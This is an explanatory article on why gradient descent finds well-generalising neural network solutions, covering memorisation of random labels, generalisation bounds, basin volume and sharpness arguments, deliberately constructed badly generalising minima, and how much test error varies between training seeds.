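# Implicit regularisation of gradient descent, and why separate training runs reach similar test error

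## Why fitting the training data does not settle which model you get

Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, without an added penalty that favours those solutions. A large neural network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, some of which work on new data and some of which fail badly. Ordinary training almost always finds one that works, and a second run from a different random start often does about as well as the first. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the training algorithm and how much to the rest of the set-up.

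### Weights, functions and loss

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier passes a picture's pixel values through several layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and produces a score for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. The architecture specifies how many layers the formula has, which units connect to which, and where the same weight appears more than once. The architecture and the weights together determine a single function from pictures to labels.

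Different weights can give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a middle layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the predictions. Two different functions can also agree on every picture in the training set and disagree on a new one. Training changes the weights, but performance on new pictures depends only on the function, so a finding about the weights does not automatically apply to the function, or vice versa.

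Training error is the share of mistakes on the examples used for training. Test error is the share of mistakes on fresh examples from the same source. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes exactly where it was, which gives an algorithm no direction to follow, so practitioners minimise a smoother quantity, the training loss:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

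Here $f_w$ is the function the network computes with weights $w$, $(x_i, y_i)$ is one of the $n$ training examples with its label, and $\ell$ is a penalty for a poor output. For classifiers, the usual penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step against the slope of this loss:

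$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t)$$

$\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the slope on a whole data set for every step is slow, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the slope on a small random batch of examples each time. An epoch is one pass through the data. A seed is the number the computer uses to generate the random starting weights and the order of the batches, and a training run is one complete training with one seed.

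Suppose a model with two weights has output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the only training example is the input $(1,1)$ with target 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this example exactly. The model is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough weights to fit the data in many different ways. Each fitting pair is an interpolating solution, a setting of the weights that fits every training example. The pairs $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ both have zero training loss, but on the new input $(1,0)$ the first gives 1 and the second gives 3.

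### Networks that can memorise anything

Real networks might have less freedom than this, because their architecture suits images and perhaps cannot express the silly solutions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes (airplane, cat, ship and so on). They trained the same networks with the same SGD settings on the true labels and on a copy of the training set where every label was drawn at random and so had no relation to its image.

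The convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image, were a small version of Inception, the same network without batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside each layer), and a small version of AlexNet, an older design. The other two networks were plain fully connected ones. Each of the five had more than a million weights, over twenty per training image. On the random labels, three of the five reached zero training error without any regulariser. A fourth had a training error of 0.18%, and the fifth, the fully connected network with a single hidden layer, had 0.66%. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

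The table gives the test errors. Explicit regularisation means any measure added to discourage memorising. Here it was weight decay, which penalises large weights, and for Inception and AlexNet also random cropping, which shows the network shifted versions of each picture.

| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels, regularisers on | Test error, true labels, regularisers off | Test error, random labels |
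|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 10.95% | 14.25% | 90.22% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1.65 million | 17.00% (weight decay only) | 18.00% | 89.88% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 18.78% | 23.93% | 90.14% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | 46.65% (weight decay only) | 47.61% | 89.52% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1.21 million | 49.61% (weight decay only) | 49.49% | 89.39% |

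Random guessing gives a test error of 90%. The network that reaches 14% when trained on true labels without any regulariser can also memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels, and it then predicts no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of wrong labels grew. They were learning from the remaining signal while also memorising the noise. The networks still fitted the training labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random pixels.

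The result held up on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million images in a thousand classes, though less cleanly. A full-size Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. On the true labels, turning off every regulariser raised the test error from 22.2% to 40.2%, where guessing would give 99.9%. The network still generalised, though much less well, and turning data augmentation (random alterations of the training images, such as cropping) back on recovered most of the lost accuracy. Explicit regularisation did sometimes prevent memorisation, since AlexNet failed to fit the random labels on CIFAR-10 once weight decay was on. Explicit regularisation therefore helps, but good test error does not depend on it.

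### Why a bound over every function is too weak

The classical way to guarantee a low test error does not ask which function the algorithm picked. Write $L_S(h)$ for the training error of a function $h$, and $L_D(h)$ for its true error rate, which test error estimates. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the guarantee in its usual form. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training sample,

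$$|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the class at once,}$$

and this has to hold whatever the source of the data. The class, for a neural network, is every function that some setting of the weights computes. If $\epsilon$ is small, low training error is enough.

The guarantee is weak because it must hold for any data source, including CIFAR-10 images with random labels. A network trained on those has a training error of 0 and a true error of about 0.9, so $\epsilon$, the bound on the gap between the two errors, cannot be much below 0.9 for this class of networks and 50,000 examples. The same $\epsilon$ applies when the labels are correct, so the guarantee shows only that Inception's test error is at most about 90%, while the measured error is 14%.

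Zhang and colleagues put the point through Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. Take functions that answer $+1$ or $-1$, toss a coin to give each training input $x_i$ a label $s_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and look for the function in the class that matches these labels best:

$$M(s) = \max_{h} \; \frac{s_1 h(x_1) + s_2 h(x_2) + \dots + s_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

The Rademacher complexity is the average of $M(s)$ over all outcomes of the coin flips. A class that can match any labels has complexity 1, the maximum, which makes the resulting bound vacuous. They show that some two-layer network with only $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it (28 by 28 pixels, three colours), that is roughly 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in their networks.

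In the experiment, SGD itself found the memorising functions. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, this rules out the reply that the class is too large, and that the bound should cover only the small, well-behaved part that SGD may reach.

None of this defeats learning theory as a whole. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the experiment never called for new foundations. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of model that works with a probability distribution over functions, reproduces the CIFAR-10 pattern: it fits noisy labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well. And older bounds exist that do not treat all functions alike. Give each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data. Then, for errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

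$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The bound adds a small penalty to the training error for functions with high prior weight and a large one for functions that memorise noise, however many such functions the class contains. One way to set the prior weights is by compressed file size, with smaller files getting more weight. If a trained CIFAR-10 network compressed to 10,000 bits (an invented figure), the penalty would be about 0.26, which is loose but informative. If the same network were stored as 1.65 million uncompressed 32-bit numbers, the penalty would be about 19, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Wilson reports that bounds of this kind give informative guarantees even for networks with billions of weights.

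The bound answers the claim that theory has nothing to offer here, but it applies after training, to whatever network came out. It does not explain why SGD should arrive at a compressible function when incompressible ones fit the training data just as well. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the length of a function's description depends on the encoding, and a different encoding can make the same function long, so calling the outcome "simple" does not yet explain it.

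### What could be doing the selecting

Since fitting the training data does not settle which model you get, something else must, and the training algorithm is the obvious candidate. Gradient descent follows a particular path from its starting point and stops at the first adequate solution it reaches. In linear models that start from zero, this is provably the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit the data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes crediting gradient descent for generalisation as the conventional wisdom.

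A rival view attributes much of the low test error to the architecture and the distribution of its random weights. On this view, most of the weight settings that fit the training data produce well-behaved functions, so almost any method not designed to find a bad fit would work, even drawing random weights until a set fits. The structure of the data has to matter as well. Labels on real photographs follow regularities in the pixels, and a preference for regular functions only helps where such regularities exist.

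In the CIFAR-10 table, changing only the labels raises Inception's test error from 14% to 90%, so the data matter. The architecture also matters a great deal, since with true labels and no regularisers, test error ranges from 14% to 49% among networks that all fit the training set. The table cannot show what SGD contributed, because every row used it. Nor can it show that the architecture acts on its own, since a convolutional network may do better partly because SGD takes a different route through its weights. For this sort of reason, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats representation, training dynamics and statistical selection as one coupled system. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that there is still no systematic account of how architecture interacts with data and training.

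### Two claims that are easy to run together

One claim is that gradient descent ends at some kinds of interpolating solutions and avoids others. Another is that training the same network twice with different seeds gives nearly equal test errors. Neither claim implies the other, so similar test errors do not establish that gradient descent favours certain solutions.

In the earlier model with two weights, the slope of the loss is always the same for $w_1$ and $w_2$, so gradient descent moves both by equal amounts. From $(0,0)$ it ends at $(1,1)$, and from $(2,-2)$ it ends at $(3,-1)$. Each run ends at the fitting pair closest to where it started. Even with a selection rule this strict, the two runs predict 1 and 3 for the same new input. An algorithm could also favour good solutions on average while its separate runs vary widely around that average.

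The last column of the table shows that networks can have similar test errors even when nothing selects a good solution. Five networks with different architectures have test errors between 89.4% and 90.2%, because practically every way of fitting random labels is wrong about nine times in ten. Low test errors could be similar for the same reason. If nearly all the weights that fit some data set had a test error close to 14%, every run would score about 14% under any algorithm that managed to fit the data. Finding out whether the algorithm is responsible requires comparing its solutions with other solutions that fit the same data, and repeating the run with new seeds does not supply those. Two networks with equal test error may also make different mistakes.

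### Language models mostly do not interpolate

Most of the theory and many of the experiments concern networks that fit their training data completely. Large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, usually do not. Olmo 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, went through 5.93 trillion tokens in its main training stage, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). That is about 850 tokens per weight, whereas the small Inception network had 33 weights per image.

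Developers increasingly repeat text in training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training mix that repeats the best material for several epochs and leaves out the medium-quality pools. But only a small number of epochs is useful. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of different sizes on a fixed stock of text. Loss on held-out text was lowest after about 15 epochs for a 127-million-weight model and after about 4 for a 2-billion-weight model.

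At that point the loss is still far from zero. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports a small model with a loss of 2.87 on held-out text after its first 10 billion tokens, which is the uncertainty of a uniform choice among about 18 tokens. Larger models reach a lower loss, but there is a minimum above zero because the same opening words continue differently in different documents. The formulas that Chai and Xiong fit to their runs include a constant for this irreducible loss. In a single pass through the data, the minimum applies to the training loss too, because the model has not trained on any batch before. The training loss is therefore in effect a running estimate of the test loss.

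Most language models therefore do not literally interpolate their training data. They may still have many different weight settings with almost the same loss, so one can still ask which of these training reaches and whether two seeds lead to equally good models. But a theorem that assumes zero training loss does not apply to them without further argument.

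## What Wu, Zhu and E found in 2017

In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017), Wu, Zhu and E asked why training from random weights keeps reaching interpolating solutions that do well on new data, when others do badly. They argued that this is mainly due to the shape of the loss surface, meaning the training loss as a function of all the weights. If they are right, almost any method that goes downhill from a random start will reach a solution that does well on new data.

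The argument uses basins of attraction. The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting weights from which a given training rule ends at that minimum, much as a lake has a catchment from which rain drains into it. The basin volume of a minimum, or of a whole group of minima, is the probability that random starting weights fall in its basin. Call a minimum good if it fits the training data and has low test error, and bad if it fits just as well and has high test error. Wu and colleagues claim that the ratio

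$$\frac{V_{\text{bad}}}{V_{\text{good}}}$$

is tiny, where $V_{\text{bad}}$ and $V_{\text{good}}$ are the total basin volumes of the two groups. If every run ends in one group or the other and the ratio is one in a million, about one run in a million ends badly.

Wu and colleagues claim that training converges to good minima, but unlike Choromanska and colleagues (2015), they do not state that most trained models have similar test error. Their CIFAR-10 runs show the difference between the two claims, because all of them avoided bad minima but their test error ranged from about 15% to 21%.

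### Full batches and other starting weights

A common explanation at the time was that the noise from SGD's random batches steers training towards simple models. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, call it the consensus explanation. Full-batch gradient descent computes every step on all the training data and so has no such noise. Wu and colleagues compared it with SGD on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They used a convolutional network called sNIN, which they kept small because full-batch training needs a lot of memory.

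In a second experiment, they trained ResNet-18, a much larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with starting weights drawn at random from four different distributions. Both experiments had six runs per setting. The table shows their accuracies converted to test errors.

| What changed between runs | Network and data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| SGD or full batches | sNIN, MNIST | 1.59% with SGD, 3.11% with full batches |
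| Distribution of the starting weights (four kinds) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 15.44% to 20.94% |
| Only the seed, within one distribution | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | spread of 0.2 to 0.6 points |

Random guessing gives about 90% error on MNIST, as it does on CIFAR-10, so a network with 3.11% error has clearly found a good minimum, and it did so without batch noise. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) had already reported almost identical behaviour from a method that uses all the data at each step. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with 13 different methods, two of which did not follow the gradient. All 13 versions generalised far better than a linear model with about 300,000 weights, which fitted the training data perfectly but got 51% of the test images wrong.

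Batch noise is therefore not necessary for a good solution, but it may still matter, since full-batch training made nearly twice as many mistakes as SGD in the table. The starting distribution also mattered. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the worst of the four distributions led to about 2,094 mistakes and the best to 1,544.

Test errors are therefore similar when the same recipe is run with different seeds. Across recipes, they are similar only when compared with the error from guessing. The second experiment also complicates the explanation, because basin volume depends on the distribution of starting weights as well as on the loss surface.

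### Making a network that fits and fails

To compare good minima with bad ones, Wu and colleagues needed some bad ones, and ordinary training did not supply them. So they added an attack set, a collection of extra examples with deliberately wrong labels, and minimised

$$L_{\text{train}}(w) + \gamma \, L_{\text{attack}}(w),$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the usual loss on the correctly labelled training set, $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on the attack set measured against the wrong labels, and $\gamma$ sets how much the attack set counts.

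An overparameterised network can make both terms small. The resulting network fits every original training example, so it is an interpolating solution to the original problem, which does not include the attack set. But its test error is high, because the test images resemble the attack images, for which it has learned wrong answers. Wu and colleagues varied $\gamma$ and the size of the attack set to produce solutions with a wide range of test errors, all with about 100% training accuracy.

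Wu, Zhu and E's small network, mLeNet, had 3,781 weights, few enough that they could compute every second derivative of the loss. They trained dozens of these networks on MNIST and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using several optimisers for variety. For MNIST, the training set was the first 512 training images, and the remaining training images were available for the attack set. A larger experiment used ResNet-32, which had about half a million weights, with the first 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images as the training set and the other 40,000 as the attack set.

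Other groups have since trained the same kind of network, with more extreme results. Huang and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18 on SVHN, one normally and one with a "poison" term that lowers the probability of the correct label on extra images. Both copies classified the whole training set correctly, but the test error was 2.9% for the normal copy and 71.8% for the poisoned one.

Badger (2022), in *Why Deep Learning Generalizes*, went further and trained a small convolutional network to classify CIFAR-10 training images correctly and test images incorrectly. It got over 90% of the training images right but only 2.4% of the test images, far worse than guessing. The usual loss gave about 60% test accuracy at the same training accuracy. The 2.4% is partly an artefact, because the test images were used in training, but the method also produced overfitting on unseen images when Badger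 replaced the test images with half of the training set. Training took many more epochs to reach bad solutions than good ones.

Bad interpolating solutions therefore exist, and gradient methods can reach them when the loss favours them. This leaves unexplained why training on the ordinary loss from a random start does not reach them.

### Curvature as a stand-in for volume

Wu and colleagues used the curvature at a minimum as a proxy for the size of its basin of attraction, reasoning that a large basin usually has a flat floor. Measuring the size directly would mean running training from a huge number of starting points.

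The tool is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. Near a minimum with loss close to zero, a move of length $t$ along direction $i$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i t^2$. The loss therefore stays below a small threshold $\epsilon$ as long as

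$$|t| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_i}}.$$

Four times the curvature halves the width. The low-loss region around the minimum is roughly an ellipsoid, and its volume is proportional to the product of its widths, so

$$\log(\text{volume}) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log \lambda_i.$$

Wu and colleagues used the sum of $\log\lambda_i$ over the $k$ largest eigenvalues as an index of inverse volume, so a higher index means a smaller region. They could not use all the eigenvalues because most were close to zero, where the formula gives an enormous volume, and a few were negative, since training had stopped slightly short of a true minimum.

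Among the small networks, the bad solutions had much larger leading eigenvalues than the good ones, and test accuracy fell as the index rose. For ResNet-32 the full Hessian took too much computation, so Wu, Zhu and E estimated its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. They nudged the weights in 100 random directions, measured how much the gradient changed, and found the same pattern.

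The Frobenius norm is a cruder measure because it does not measure volume. A minimum with curvatures of 10 and 10 in two directions has a norm of about 14.1, and so does one with curvatures of 14.14 and 0.01, but the low-loss region of the second is about 27 times larger. Even for the small networks, Wu and colleagues found that the index could hardly separate minima with equal test accuracy, and they called for a better measure that is not purely local.

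What turns a modest difference in width into an overwhelming one is the number of dimensions. Suppose a bad minimum is only 1% narrower than a good one in each of mLeNet's 3,781 directions. The ratio of the two volumes is

$$0.99^{3781} \approx 3 \times 10^{-17}.$$

Badger gives a similar example in which one basin is two-thirds as wide as another in each of 1,000 directions, giving a ratio of about 1 in $10^{176}$. But the effect depends on how many directions differ. If the same 1% gap affected only 50 directions, the ratio would be about 0.6, and bad minima would be nearly as easy to hit as good ones. Most eigenvalues are near zero, so the argument depends on a limited number of steep directions in which good and bad solutions differ by much more than 1%.

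Huang and colleagues measured the width of each minimum by moving away from it along 3,000 random directions until the loss passed 0.1, then combining the distances into a volume. This method doesn't rely on second derivatives. On SVHN, the good minima had volumes at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the bad ones.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, show that this kind of estimate is usually far too low, by millions of orders of magnitude in high dimensions, because a random direction almost never lines up with the few long axes that hold most of the volume. They partly corrected for this by sampling flatter directions more often. They also measured a different region, the set of weights around a trained network that give nearly the same outputs as it does. On that measure, a poisoned CIFAR-10 network with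 3.4 million weights still had a smaller volume than a normal one, with or without the correction. The ranking has therefore held up under a better estimator and another definition of volume, but the ratio's size is still unknown.

### The theorem for two-layer networks

Wu and colleagues also offered a mathematical reason for bad solutions to be sharp, for a network with one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \sum_k a_k \, \sigma(b_k \cdot x + c_k).$$

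Hidden unit $k$ multiplies the input $x$ by the weights $b_k$, adds a number $c_k$ called its bias, applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$, and contributes to the output with weight $a_k$. Wu, Zhu and E measured the complexity of the network's function $f$ by the average squared slope of its output with respect to the input, $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_x f\|^2$. A function whose output changes abruptly between similar inputs scores high.

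The key step is that a change in the input and a change in a bias affect a hidden unit in the same way, since both only shift the number that goes into $\sigma$. The slope with respect to the input is therefore a combination of the slopes with respect to the biases:

$$\nabla_x f = \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial c_k} \, b_k.$$

Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_x f\|^2 = \sum_{j,k} (b_j \cdot b_k)\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_k}\right].$$

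At an interpolating solution under squared loss, the averages in the square brackets, taken over the training examples, are exactly the entries of the Hessian for the biases, $H_c$. Applying $uv \le \tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + v^2)$ to each term of the sum then yields

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_x f\|^2 \;\le\; \|H_c\|_F^2 + \Big(\sum_k \|b_k\|^2\Big)^2,$$

where $\|H_c\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The full statement has two further terms. One vanishes as the training loss goes to zero, and the other is a sampling error that shrinks with more training data.

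Suppose, for illustration, that the squared input weights add up to 1. A function with an average squared slope of 50 must then have $\|H_c\|_F^2$ of at least 99, so it has to be sharp. If the squared input weights add up to 10 instead, the last term is 100, and under the bound the same function need not be sharp. The argument therefore depends on small weights, and Wu and colleagues point out that training normally starts near zero and explores the region around it. They also use small weights to answer a known objection, that rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing the function.

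So when the weight norms are small, a complex function must be sharp. Wu and colleagues also conclude from the bound that simple functions lie in flat regions. This does not follow, because the bound only sets a minimum sharpness for complex functions, so simple functions could be sharp too.

A counterexample is easy to build by adding two hidden units to any network that fits the data. The units have identical small input weights and identical biases, but one has output weight $+100$ and the other $-100$. They cancel on every input, so the function is exactly as simple as before. But a small change to just one of the biases breaks the cancellation, and wherever $\sigma$ has slope 1, the output moves a hundred times as far as the bias. If $\sigma$ has slope 1 on half the training examples and slope 0 on the rest, the Hessian gains diagonal entries of 5,000. Training from small weights may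 well never produce such a pair, but the theorem does not prove that.

The theorem covers one step of a longer argument, which requires that bad solutions be complex, that complex solutions be sharp, and that sharp solutions be hard to reach from a random start. It covers the second step, for two-layer networks with small weights. The first step is plausible for networks that have fitted thousands of wrong labels, though a smooth function can also be wrong. The evidence that good solutions are flat is experimental.

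An appendix of the paper contrasts this with models that are linear in their weights, where all solutions have the same curvature. In the earlier model with two weights and one training example, the squared loss is proportional to $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, and its Hessian is the same at $(1,1)$ as at $(3,-1)$. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ still ends at $(1,1)$, the smallest weights that fit the example, without any penalty. Wu and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that only an added penalty can lead such a model to the better solution, and differences in curvature cannot be the only way that gradient descent selects a solution.

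### From sharp minima to rare failures

Wu, Zhu and E conclude that random starts lead to good minima with overwhelming probability, but their runs alone support a much weaker claim. None of the 24 ResNet-18 runs ended at a bad minimum. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in 24 runs is $(1-p)^{24}$, which drops to 5% at $p \approx 0.12$. The runs therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 12%. Each starting distribution had six runs, so the limit for any one of them is about 39%. Showing in this way that fewer than one run in a thousand fails would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, so the case for a tiny failure rate has to come from the curvature.

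The volume of a basin depends on where its edges are, but curvature only describes the area close to the minimum. For example, a single weight might start at a random point between 0 and 10, with a ridge in the loss at 9, a very sharp minimum at 2 at the foot of a long gentle slope, and a flat minimum at 9.5. Gradient descent with small steps would reach the sharp minimum from 90% of the starting points. Scherlis and Belrose make this distinction, and reserve "basin" for the whole region that flows towards a low-loss area. Huang and colleagues measured the low-loss area around a minimum, and Scherlis and Belrose measured the area where the network's outputs barely change, so neither group measured the whole basin. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the set of starting weights that lead to a given trained behaviour, which would come very close to the probability that Wu and colleagues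 wanted, but they leave this to future work.

Work on other high-dimensional systems shows that local measurements can badly underestimate the size of a basin. Zhang and Strogatz, in *Basins with tentacles* (2021), studied rings of oscillators that pull their neighbours into step and can settle into several different patterns. They disturbed each pattern slightly to find how far it could move and still return, then built a box of that size around it. Together the boxes missed almost all of the state space, even though every starting state has to lead somewhere. Most of each basin lay in long, thin tentacles far from the pattern. *The tentacles landscape* (2026) describes the same failure of local boxes and notes earlier reports of octopus-shaped basins in packings of spheres.

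*Rare but stable* (2026), a study of oscillators that also move, describes an exception. For the states it examines, the local measurement correctly locates the edge of the basin. The paper attributes this to every unit interacting with all the others, whereas tentacles need local rearrangements. These studies show that the link between a flat floor and a large basin, which Wu and colleagues assumed, has to be checked. They do not show that the curvature index ranks basins wrongly, because neither kind of system is a neural network.

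The number of minima matters as much as their size. If each bad minimum has $3 \times 10^{-17}$ of the volume of a good one, bad minima still occupy more total volume when they outnumber good ones by more than about $3 \times 10^{16}$ to one, which is plausible in high dimensions. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* took the view that the vast majority of minima in large networks would overfit horribly. That view is compatible with the conclusion of Wu and colleagues only if the good minima are large enough to compensate for being fewer. The attack-set method finds bad minima one at a time and does not show how many there are.

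High dimension can also work against training. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) constructs a data set for a single neuron in which every weight has a good minimum and a bad one. As the number of weights grows, the probability of starting in a basin whose minimum has a high training loss approaches 1 exponentially fast. This is not an example of a network that fits the training data but generalises badly. But it rules out any general law that the best minima have the largest basins, so whether they do depends on the data and the architecture.

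The comparison is also confounded, because the attack-set networks had to fit more examples as well as wrong labels. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, separated the two by adding correctly labelled data. They compared networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images with networks trained on only 60, and measured the low-loss volume around each using the loss on those 60 images, which both kinds of network fit. The networks trained on all 60,000 had smaller volumes, even though their test error was about 2%, compared with about 32% for the others.

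Extra data makes a solution sharper even when all the labels are right, so some of the sharpness that Wu and colleagues saw may come from fitting more examples. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because Fan and colleagues also found that wrong labels shrink the volume considerably more than the same number of right ones. Their result is mostly consistent with volume influencing where training ends, because training on 60 images does end at the larger minima. But it contradicts the assumption that the largest minima are good, since with little data they are mediocre.

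Wu and colleagues describe the outcome as "almost sure" convergence, which in mathematics means convergence with probability 1. A small ratio of volumes does not establish that. Gradient descent that starts close enough to a stable bad minimum will stay there, so the bad basins have positive volume, and the normal distribution used to draw the starting weights gives them positive probability. At a ratio of $10^{-17}$ this would not matter in practice, because no one would ever see a failure, but that ratio comes from an illustration, not a measurement.

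The probability also holds only for the usual random starts. Liu and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then continued from those weights with the true labels. With plain SGD the network again fitted every training image, but its test error was 44.0%, compared with 15.2% from an ordinary random start. Choosing this bad starting point required no knowledge of the true labels. The weights that fitted the random labels were about as far from the original random start as the good solution was. From those weights, plain SGD moved only about a fifth as far as it does from a random start, and stopped at a bad minimum nearby. These results fit the volume account fairly well, with bad basins lying close to the usual starting points but random starts still missing them.

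The experiment fits less well with the view that the loss surface alone explains low test error. Liu and colleagues repeated it with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one and leaves the loss function unchanged. From the same kind of bad start, test error was 11.0%, almost the same as the 10.8% from a random start. Starting weights that lie in a bad basin under plain SGD are therefore in a good one when momentum is added, even though the loss surface is the same.

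## How much test error differs between training runs

Researchers measure how much training runs differ by training many times with different seeds, keeping the data, architecture, step size and number of epochs fixed, and comparing the test errors. The spread has two parts. Some networks may have a lower true error than others, which test error only estimates. But networks with the same true error also get different scores on a particular test set, because it contains a limited number of examples. Most papers report only the combined spread, which can make the runs look more different than they are.

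### The spread that a finite test set produces

Take a test set of $n$ images, and let $p_i$ be the chance that a run with a new seed gets image $i$ wrong. Write $e_i = 1$ if the run gets the image wrong and $e_i = 0$ if it gets it right. The test error of the run is

$$E = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n}.$$

Each $e_i$ is a biased coin flip, with variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Suppose that mistakes on different images are independent across runs, so that a run which gets one image wrong is no more likely than any other run to get a second image wrong. The variances then add up, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

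$$\text{Var}(E) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i).$$

The spread in test error between runs comes entirely from images that some runs classify correctly and others misclassify. Images with the same result in every run affect each run's error equally.

For example, suppose every run classifies the same 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and independently has an even chance of missing each of the other 1,000. The mean error is 5%. The variance is $1{,}000 \times 0.25 / 10^8 = 2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, so the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points, and about two-thirds of runs have a test error between 4.84% and 5.16%. Any two runs differ in correctness on about 500 images, because exactly one of them is right on about half of the 1,000 uncertain images. On a much larger test set of the same kind, every run would have an error very close to 5%, so no run is really better than another.

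The same mean error is compatible with other spreads. The standard deviation would be zero if every run missed the same 500 images, and 0.22 points if every run independently had a 5% chance of missing each image. Independent mistakes can't produce a larger spread at this mean error, so a larger spread means that mistakes tend to occur together in the same runs. The obvious cause is that some runs are better than others.

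### Lucky seeds in image classification

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, searched for unusually good and bad seeds by training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds per run. The mean test error was 9.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Errors ranged from 9.17% to 10.99%, and computer-vision researchers would normally treat an improvement of that size as real progress. But the gap between the best and worst seeds grows with the number of runs. Ten thousand draws from a normal distribution with this standard deviation would typically span about 1.8 points, which matches Picard's result.

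Picard also trained 500 networks for longer. Their error averaged 9.30%, and its standard deviation stopped shrinking at 0.20 points once accuracy had levelled off. Independent mistakes at that error rate can produce a standard deviation of up to 0.29 points without any run being better, so Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others does not follow.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested whether some training runs produce better networks than others. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each time. The mean test error was 5.58%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some networks were really better, those that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the best quarter of the runs on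 the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

With so many runs, Jordan could also estimate each $p_i$ as the share of networks that missed image $i$. Putting these shares into the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. Individual pairs of images also fit the independence assumption. In one pair, 36.2% of networks got the first image right and 60.7% got the second right. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%.

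The small excess over the formula gives an estimate of how much true error varies. A network that is better overall makes fewer mistakes on many images at once, which adds to the variance of test error. Jordan proved that

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(E) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\right)$$

is on average equal to the variance of true error, provided the test images are independent draws from the source. For the 64-epoch runs, this gives a standard deviation in true error of 0.033 points. If the distribution is roughly normal, about 95% of the networks have a true error within 0.07 points of the mean. A thousand runs of ResNet-18 on ImageNet gave almost the same figure, 0.034 points. The seed-to-seed spread of 0.2 to 0.6 points in Wu, Zhu and E's ResNet-18 runs is also small enough for independent mistakes to explain.

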